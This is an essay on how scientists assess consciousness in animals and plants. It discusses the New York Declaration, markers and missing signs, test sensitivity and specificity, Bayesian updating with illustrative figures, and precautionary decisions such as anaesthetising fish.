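In April 2024 Kristin Andrews, Jonathan Birch and the philosopher Jeff Sebo launched the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, with 40 initial signatories. Many of the experiments above, including the bees' ball-rolling and Crook's work on octopuses, are in its background document. The text, which Andrews, in *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, gives in full, makes three claims:

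1. There is strong scientific support for consciousness in other mammals and in birds.
2. There is at least a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and in many invertebrates, including at minimum octopuses and their relatives, crabs and their relatives, and insects.
3. Where there is such a possibility, it is irresponsible to ignore it in decisions that affect the animal.

The second claim is weaker than many reports of it. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare* (2024) goes well beyond what the signatories agreed to. Andrews writes that they concluded only that the question deserves research and that people should take precautions in the meantime, not that insects are obviously conscious. She herself would go further and have scientists presume that all animals are conscious. The declaration gives no figure for how probable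 a "realistic possibility" is, and its words "at minimum" leave open whether jellyfish and nematodes belong on the list.

The Hill's *It's 'irresponsible' to ignore widespread consciousness across animal world* describes heated debate at the launch about whether to issue such a statement. Lau objects to the phrase "wide agreement" because some well-known researchers, such as Joseph LeDoux, doubt that we can attribute consciousness even to rodents. He also thinks the signatories define consciousness as raw experience but support their claims with evidence of learning, memory and problem-solving. Birch told him that experience and flexible behaviour might turn out to be closely linked, even though they are different ideas.

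Lau's objection is strongest against the first claim, because "strong scientific support" suggests that we have a reliable way to measure consciousness. It is weaker against the second, because one can think that a bee's behaviour might be unconscious and still accept a realistic possibility that it isn't.

Hanoch Ben-Yami, a philosopher at the Central European University, raised the opposite objection to the declaration in *The Vienna Declaration on The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (Ben-Yami, 2024). He argues that its idea of consciousness is confused and inherited from Descartes, who placed colours and sounds inside the mind. Without that idea, he thinks, the declaration claims only that animals see, hear and have sensations, which everyone already knew. This argument is less persuasive for a bee or a jellyfish than it may be for a dog, because people disagree about whether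 bees and jellyfish have sensations or only detect things.

A declaration can show how many experts hold a view, but the number of signatures adds little evidence beyond the experiments, because most of the signatories were judging the same studies.

### When a comparison carries weight

An animal comparison is most useful when a different result was possible and would have changed our minds. The test with the broken pattern of tones qualifies because awareness seems to affect the result in people, and bees might well fail it. Shared descent is also good evidence when the animal falls between two others on the evolutionary tree that have the trait, as squid do for learning. It is weaker evidence for the electric fish, which lies outside the group formed by mammals and birds, and weaker still for the bee.

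A comparison merely repeats an assumption if that assumption decides what counts as a match. Suppose someone picks the central complex because it resembles the midbrain, and picks the midbrain because they already think it is enough for consciousness. Finding a central complex in one more insect then adds no evidence that the insect is conscious. The same problem arises when a sceptic denies that bees are conscious because they have no cortex, unless the sceptic can show that nothing else could do the cortex's job. Crump and colleagues point out that crustaceans see well with eyes built quite differently from ours, but we know this only because we can test their sight.

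## Missing signs, and how to combine the evidence

A sceptic might say that bees can't be conscious because they have no cortex, or dismiss the nautilus because it meets only one of eight criteria for sentience. Both arguments rely on missing signs. Anyone who tests an unfamiliar organism will probably have a few passes, a few failures and many tests nobody has tried, and must decide how much each should count.

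### Whether a missing marker counts against consciousness

A marker is an observable trait, such as trace conditioning, that people take as evidence of consciousness. They disagree about what to conclude when they look for a marker and don't find it. Branding calls the two positions the symmetry view and the asymmetry view. On the symmetry view, an organism is probably not conscious if good experiments show that it lacks enough of the markers. On the asymmetry view, markers can only count in favour of consciousness, and their absence is not evidence either way.

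Branding traces much of this disagreement to how people choose their markers. Some take them from a theory of human consciousness. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, for instance, thinks that a person becomes conscious of something when attention makes a perceptual representation of it available to working memory. He cites evidence of this process in mammals, birds and even insects, but says that fish, reptiles and octopuses may lack it. Yet he doesn't conclude that fish aren't conscious, because their brains might produce consciousness in some other way. Brian Key, by contrast, argues that fish feel no pain because they lack the neural machinery that produces it in people. His conclusion follows only if no other machinery could produce pain.

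Other methods, including one worked out by Kristin Andrews, start from the features that make people see a mind in something. Suppose people see minds only in creatures with human-like facial expressions, namely humans and other primates. Researchers then look for other traits these animals share, find that they all have a prefrontal cortex, and extend the list, with less confidence, to every mammal that has one. But the first sample may be unrepresentative, just as someone who had learned what flowers are from yellow daffodils alone might not recognise a purple pansy. Branding also compares this method to a metal detector that can't pick up titanium. When the detector finds nothing, the ground may still contain titanium. A list of defeaters would help to rule creatures out, but people can't easily agree on one without a theory.

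Researchers who start from what consciousness does are in a better position to infer its absence. Birch's facilitation hypothesis is that consciousness makes a cluster of abilities easier. If that's right, researchers can test for those abilities and sometimes find that an animal lacks them. The conclusion that the animal isn't conscious would still be uncertain, just as someone who knew only that penguins can't fly could reasonably but wrongly guess that they have no wings.

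This approach assumes that consciousness does the same thing in every lineage. Branding doubts that anyone has shown this. The facilitation hypothesis also doesn't imply that every conscious creature has these abilities. A very simple animal might have experiences but be incapable of the kinds of learning that consciousness would make easier.

Branding thinks that none of the three approaches can currently show that an organism isn't conscious. But the asymmetry view goes too far if it means that failing a test has no effect on the probability of consciousness. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a patch of ground contains metal the detector would pick up, and a 10 per cent chance that it contains only titanium. If the detector stays silent, the chance that there is any metal falls from 30 per cent to 12.5. Whenever passing a test makes consciousness more likely, failing it must make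 consciousness less likely, even if only slightly. But the asymmetry view is right that nobody knows how many conscious creatures lack the markers people look for, so nobody can say how far the probability should fall.

A failed test also doesn't necessarily show that an ability is absent. Suppose researchers test whether a species learns to avoid a place where it was hurt, an example Seth and Dienes (2017) use in *The value of Bayesian statistics for assessing credible evidence of animal sentience*. If the result isn't statistically significant, the species may lack the ability, or the experiment may have been too small to detect it, and the usual statistics can't show which. Seth and Dienes recommend calculating a Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit one hypothesis than the other. A factor close to 1 means the experiment was uninformative and the researchers need more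 data.

A conscious organism may clearly fail a test because of when it is tested. In *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases*, Negro and Mudrik point out that someone who is dreaming is conscious but would fail a test that requires following instructions. If consciousness comes in degrees, a test might also miss the faintest kinds.

### Presuming that all animals are conscious

Andrews thinks researchers should stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious. In *All Animals are Conscious* (Andrews, 2022), she argues that the method almost guarantees a positive answer for any animal researchers choose to study, including sponges.

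Andrews's main example is the nematode *C. elegans*. *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?* (Quaid, 2025) summarises her argument. Andrews applied the eight criteria that Birch, Browning and colleagues had used for octopuses and crabs, and judged that the worm clearly meets four of them, as many as squid do. It has nerve endings that detect damage and brain regions that combine information, and it is capable of sophisticated associative learning. Morphine also slows its reaction to heat, and larger doses slow it more.

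This leaves three options, which Andrews sets out in *New paper in Mind & Language*. Researchers can accept that the worms are conscious, reject the particular markers, or stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious. She chooses the last. She thinks researchers need a secure theory of consciousness to decide which animals are conscious, and that they will get one sooner if they presume all animals are and study *how* each one is conscious. She treats this presumption as open to revision, since some species may turn out not to be conscious.

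The claim about sponges is doubtful. The biologist Meghan Barrett replies that sponges have no neurons, so they fail at least the first three criteria and probably most of the others. She adds that it matters which criteria an animal meets, as well as how many. That point also applies to the nematode, since three of the four criteria it meets concern its anatomy and chemistry, and an animal could have damage detectors and respond to morphine without feeling anything.

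The presumption could also bias the theory it is supposed to lead to. If researchers count sponges among their conscious cases, they will have to look for something sponges and people share, which will probably be very widespread. They could then hardly use the theory to discover that sponges aren't conscious. Andrews hopes that scientists will look for differences between conscious and unconscious behaviour within a species. That would help, because a species might show no such difference, although this result is hard to interpret.

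It is also unclear why the presumption should stop at animals. *Everything and nothing is conscious* (2026) considers several alternatives, such as presuming consciousness in everything alive or in everything with a nervous system. Sponges are animals, but they have no neurons, just like plants. If presuming that sponges are conscious leads to better questions about them, the same presumption might also lead to better questions about plants.

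The same paper distinguishes a working hypothesis, which researchers adopt because it leads to useful experiments, from what they believe on the evidence. Andrews's proposal is much easier to accept as a working hypothesis. A biologist who asks how a nautilus experiences light may design a better experiment than one who asks whether it experiences anything. But people who explore an idea for long enough tend to find it more plausible, even if they said at first that they were only exploring it. The philosophers Mike Dacey and Elliott Sober would avoid this problem by having no default. Researchers can do this by giving each possibility a probability and changing it as results come in, but they need to know how good their tests are.

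### Checking a test without an answer key

The makers of a pregnancy test can try it on women known to be pregnant and women known not to be. The share of pregnant women who test positive is the test's sensitivity, and the share of non-pregnant women who test negative is its specificity. For a test of consciousness, sensitivity is the share of conscious creatures that pass, and specificity is the share of non-conscious creatures that fail.

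A test can have high specificity but low sensitivity, or the reverse. In the command-following test, researchers ask an unresponsive patient in a brain scanner to imagine playing tennis or walking through their home. The patient passes if their brain activity resembles that of healthy people doing the same. In *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, Bayne, Seth and colleagues consider this test highly specific, since a person who can follow such an instruction is very probably conscious. Its sensitivity is presumably lower, because a conscious patient might not hear or understand the instruction.

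Both figures depend on who is taking the test. Holding a conversation is an excellent sign of consciousness in people but a much less specific one in chatbots, which learn to do it from human writing. Similarly, a learning test that works well on people could work poorly on insects if insects can learn the same thing unconsciously.

Nobody knows which insects, if any, are conscious, so researchers have to estimate these figures indirectly. Bayne and colleagues discuss three strategies. One is to argue that a new test is a variant of one that people already trust. Doctors accept that a patient who squeezes a hand on request is conscious, so they can reasonably accept that a patient who imagines tennis on request is conscious too. But this strategy can't extend the test beyond people, since a bee can't follow spoken instructions.

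Another strategy is to derive the test from a theory of consciousness, but researchers take at least 22 such theories seriously and would need tests to find out which is right.

Bayne and colleagues prefer to treat consciousness as a natural kind, a category whose members share an underlying nature and not just a superficial resemblance. Bayne and Shea explain this strategy in *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds* with the history of hepatitis. Doctors once diagnosed it from symptoms such as jaundice and fever. They noticed that one form came in outbreaks, while another took longer to appear and seemed to have no chain of infection. They later connected the second form with blood transfusions. Different viruses turned out to cause the two forms. Doctors now test for the viruses, and the result can overrule a diagnosis based on symptoms.

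To do the same for consciousness, researchers would begin with people who can report their experiences and find out which tests agree. They would then try those tests on slightly less familiar groups, adjust their confidence in each test, and move on to even less familiar groups. Bayne and colleagues illustrate this with four imaginary tests that agree in healthy adults. Tests 2 and 4 also agree in all three neighbouring groups, but test 3 agrees with them in only one. Researchers should then trust test 3 less, even in healthy adults.

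Ian Phillips objects that researchers disagree so much about what counts as evidence that they might start with different samples and end up with different clusters. Bayne and Shea reply that the disagreement is smaller than it looks, since nearly everyone accepts verbal report and intentional action as signs. They also expect groups with different starting points to converge if there is a natural kind to find. They admit that the groups could instead end up with two different kinds, much as doctors found two viruses.

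Another worry is that researchers who start with people will find only human consciousness. Bayne and Shea compare this to studying nitrogen at room temperature and concluding that it has to be a gas. Chemists avoided that mistake once they understood why nitrogen is a gas under ordinary conditions. If researchers knew what produces the signs of consciousness in people, they might be able to tell which signs a bee could lack and still be conscious. This would require a much better understanding than anyone has now.

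Agreement between tests also doesn't show what they are measuring. They might all be measuring alertness, for instance. Agreement is most convincing when the tests are very different, because they are less likely to share the same mistake.

### Where animals belong in the sequence

Bayne and colleagues suggest starting with difficult human cases, such as infants and unresponsive patients, before moving on to animals. In *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, Brown, Paul and Birch accept the natural-kind strategy but call this order a "massive misstep".

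Their main reason is that researchers need groups that can take many tests to find out which tests agree. An unresponsive patient can take only a few, while a rat or a bee can take tests of learning, decision-making and uncertainty, which researchers can often combine with masking. Researchers can also compare many species, and young animals with old ones. Brown and colleagues complain that the original proposal left out nearly all the tests that people use on animals. The proposal also rated one measure of brain complexity as possibly applicable to xenobots, which are small artificial organisms made from animal cells, but not to birds.

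They also question what it means for a group to be "close" to healthy adults. Bayne and colleagues concede that a newborn baby is closer than an adult octopus by some measures, such as ancestry, but perhaps not by others, such as cognitive ability.

There is a strong case for including animals early, but some patients recover and may be able to say what they experienced, which a bee can't do. Negro and Mudrik report that a measure of brain complexity is very good at predicting which patients will regain consciousness. To obtain it, researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain and record how complex the electrical response is. A later recovery doesn't prove that the patient was conscious during the test, but it is an independent outcome to compare the result with. It would therefore make sense to study patients and animals at the same time, using animals to see which tests agree and patients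 to check some of those tests against recovery.

### How a result changes the odds

With even rough estimates of sensitivity and specificity, researchers can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a result should change their minds. The rule is simplest when probabilities are written as odds, so that 10 per cent becomes 1 to 9.

> Odds after the test = odds before the test × (chance that a conscious creature gets this result ÷ chance that a non-conscious creature gets it)

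The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real animal. Suppose a learning test has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9, meaning that conscious creatures pass it 70 per cent of the time and non-conscious ones 10 per cent of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that a creature is conscious by 7. If someone gave the honeybee a 10 per cent chance of being conscious, a pass would raise the odds from 1:9 to 7:9, or a chance of about 44 per cent.

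Suppose that 100 of 1,000 species are conscious, and that 70 of those 100 pass a test for consciousness. Even a good test makes some mistakes, so suppose that 90 of the other 900 also pass. Then 70 of the 160 species that pass are conscious.

A failure multiplies the odds by 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or a third. The table compares this test with one that has the same sensitivity but a specificity of only 0.6.

| Probability before the test | Pass, specificity 0.9 | Failure, specificity 0.9 | Pass, specificity 0.6 | Failure, specificity 0.6 |
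|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 44% | 3.6% | 16% | 5% |
| 50% | 88% | 25% | 64% | 33% |

A pass on the less specific test multiplies the odds of consciousness by only 1.75. Many behaviours that impress people are probably evidence of similar or lesser strength, because spinal cords and amoebae can produce something like them.

The prior probability that an animal is conscious matters as much as the test. Two people could agree about a result and still disagree about the animal because one started at 1 per cent and the other at 50. Seth and Dienes would require each person to state a starting probability and defend it with other evidence, such as anatomy. They think the same behaviour could persuade us that an octopus is conscious but not that a nautilus is, because the octopus starts with a higher probability.

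The calculation also shows that the asymmetry view is partly right. Suppose a demanding test has a specificity of 0.99, but only one conscious creature in ten can pass it. A pass multiplies the odds of consciousness by 10, raising a probability of 10 per cent to 53 per cent. A failure lowers it only to about 9 per cent. Failing such a test is therefore very weak evidence against consciousness. Failure is much stronger evidence when nearly every conscious creature would pass the test.

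Results can also conflict. Suppose the bee passes this demanding test but fails the ordinary one, which has a specificity of 0.9. If the two tests are independent, the odds that it is conscious go up by a factor of 10 and down by a factor of 3, which leaves a probability of about 27 per cent. The pass counts for more because non-conscious creatures would rarely pass the demanding test, while conscious creatures often fail the ordinary one.

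### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the bee passes three learning tests, each with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9. If the tests were independent, each pass would multiply the odds that the bee is conscious by 7. All three together would multiply the odds by 343, raising a 10 per cent chance to 97 per cent.

But the tests may not be independent. An excellent working memory might let an unconscious animal pass tests of both trace conditioning and rapid reversal. Suppose that among creatures that passed the first test, 90 per cent of the conscious ones and 60 per cent of the unconscious ones also pass the second. The second pass then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which raises the probability that the bee is conscious from 44 per cent to 54 per cent. Assuming independence would have given 84 per cent. If every creature that passes one test also passes the other, the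 second pass adds no evidence.

Koch (2026), in *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, makes the general point that combining several signs requires an estimate of how they depend on each other. Counting the criteria each organism meets and comparing the totals is therefore misleading. An animal whose brain regions combine information from several senses will often also have nerves that send those regions information about injury, so meeting both criteria is weaker evidence than meeting two independent ones.

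Birch's proposal doesn't conflict with this, even though he is looking for abilities that go together. If one mask stopped all of them while leaving simpler learning intact, he would count that as a single result, not as a separate pass for each ability. The weight of that result depends on how often it would occur in a creature that experienced nothing.

No calculation of this sort can be better than its inputs. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 70 per cent chance. Nobody can check estimates about bees this way, because nobody finds out afterwards which species were conscious. The estimates are useful mainly because making them requires people to state their assumptions. As Negro and Mudrik point out, a 60 per cent probability that a creature is conscious doesn't mean that the creature is 60 per cent conscious.

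### What it would mean if a plant passed

Branding opens with a story from the Tibetan philosopher Gendun Chopel, who died in 1951. Some people had argued that trees are sentient because their leaves fold at night. The traditional Buddhist reply was that leather would then be sentient too, because it shrinks near a fire. The leather is a negative control that shows the test is too easy to pass. Chopel wondered whether anyone would dare give the same reply if shown a Venus flytrap.

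Liz Irvine's argument about nematodes, in *Developing Valid Behavioral Indicators of Animal Pain*, has the same structure as the reply about leather. As Negro and Mudrik present it, nematodes weigh food against harm but are too simple to be conscious, so this behaviour can't be a valid test. They find the argument compelling in a way, but also circular. We use tests of consciousness to find out which creatures are conscious, but here we would be using an opinion about which creatures are conscious to decide whether to accept the test. They ask what someone should conclude if an indoor plant passed several tests that otherwise seemed to work.

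Bayes' rule avoids the circular reasoning because it lets a person be unsure about the plant and the test at the same time. Suppose someone thinks a test is equally likely to have a specificity of 0.9 or 0.6, with a sensitivity of 0.7 either way. I will call the more specific version the good test. The table uses made-up numbers again to show how this person's beliefs should change if a plant passes.

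| Chance that the plant is conscious, before | After it passes | Chance that the test is good, before | After the plant passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 50% | 21% |
| 50% | 74% | 50% | 42% |

If a plant passes the test, someone who had given it a 1 per cent chance of being conscious should mostly become less confident in the test, while someone who had given it 50 per cent should mostly become more confident that the plant is conscious. Both responses are reasonable, but each person should also make the other adjustment a little. Someone who only dismissed the test, without raising the plant's probability at all, would be treating it as certain that plants aren't conscious.

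The plant's pass can also weaken the evidence from a pass by the bee. If the sceptic gave the bee a 10 per cent chance of being conscious and trusted the test equally in both species, a pass by the bee would have raised that chance to about 24 per cent before anyone tested the plant. After the plant passed, it would raise the chance only to 19 per cent.

This assumes that the test is as specific for bees as it is for plants, which may be false. Researchers would have to find out how the plant passed. If leftover calcium explained its success, they could lengthen the gap until the calcium was gone and use the improved test on both organisms. Brown and Birch take a similar approach to the nematode, asking what kind of trade-off it makes and through what mechanism.

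A negative control is useful only for tests that it might pass. The flytrap is therefore useful for checking tests of short-term memory, but not tests of rapid reversal until someone shows that it can learn.

The philosopher Chauncey Maher argues in *The Indeterminacy of Plant Consciousness* that the word "conscious" may neither definitely apply nor definitely fail to apply to plants. If so, a plant that passed a test for consciousness would be neither a true positive nor a false positive. Researchers could still use the plant to learn how an organism without a brain passes the test, but not to measure the test's specificity.

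### Acting under uncertainty

A scientist who put the chance that an electric fish is conscious at 44 per cent shouldn't write in a textbook that it is. But she may have good reason to give the fish an anaesthetic before fitting it with a tag. Publishing a false claim and hurting an animal have different consequences, so stating that the fish is conscious can require more confidence than giving it an anaesthetic.

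A simple rule is to take a precaution when the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm, is greater than the precaution's drawbacks. Suppose the pain of tagging a fish would be 20 times as bad as the drawbacks of using an anaesthetic. The anaesthetic is worth using if the chance that the fish would feel pain is more than 5 per cent. If closing a fishery would prevent only twice as much harm as it caused, the chance that the fish would feel pain would have to be above 50 per cent.

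The relevant probability is that the fish is sentient, not just conscious. If there is a 44 per cent chance that the fish is conscious, and a conscious fish has a 50 per cent chance of being able to feel pain, the probability that it is sentient is 22 per cent. That is still more than enough to justify using the anaesthetic, but not closing the fishery.

Seth and Dienes quote a simpler rule that Birch has proposed for animal welfare law. Under this rule, the evidence of sentience is sufficient for a whole order of animals, such as the one containing bees, wasps and ants, once sound experiments on any of its species have turned up even one credible indicator. Lawmakers can apply the rule without calculating probabilities, but they would have to agree on which indicators are credible, and the nematode shows how hard that can be.

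Seth and Dienes approve of Birch's low standard of evidence, but would set it with Bayes factors. They suggest requiring less evidence for fish than for other animals if the number of fish at stake would make a mistake especially serious. That number should affect how likely fish pain has to be before people act, but not the estimate of how likely it is.

Jeff Sebo, one of the philosophers who launched the New York Declaration, has described two approaches. On the precautionary view, people compare how bad each mistake would be and avoid the worse one. On the expected weight view, they also consider how likely each mistake is. *Everything and nothing is conscious* gives the example of an ant that has a 10 per cent chance of being conscious and, if conscious, could suffer 10 per cent as much as a human. Its worst apparent pain should then count for about 1 per cent as much as a human's.

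The expected weight view is more sensitive to evidence, but it can give a lot of weight to creatures that are very unlikely to feel anything. A field of wheat contains millions of plants, so even a tiny probability that each one is sentient could add up to a large total. Some philosophers therefore propose ignoring probabilities below some threshold, but their thresholds range from one in ten thousand to one in ten quadrillion. The calculation also depends on how much a sentient plant could suffer, which nobody has a good way to estimate.

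False positives also do harm, because money spent protecting organisms that feel nothing can't be spent on animals that feel. Wheat has a low probability of being conscious, and giving it up would do enormous harm, so the sensible response for now is probably to fund a few more experiments. Anaesthetic for a fish is cheap enough that a laboratory needn't wait for more evidence before using it.
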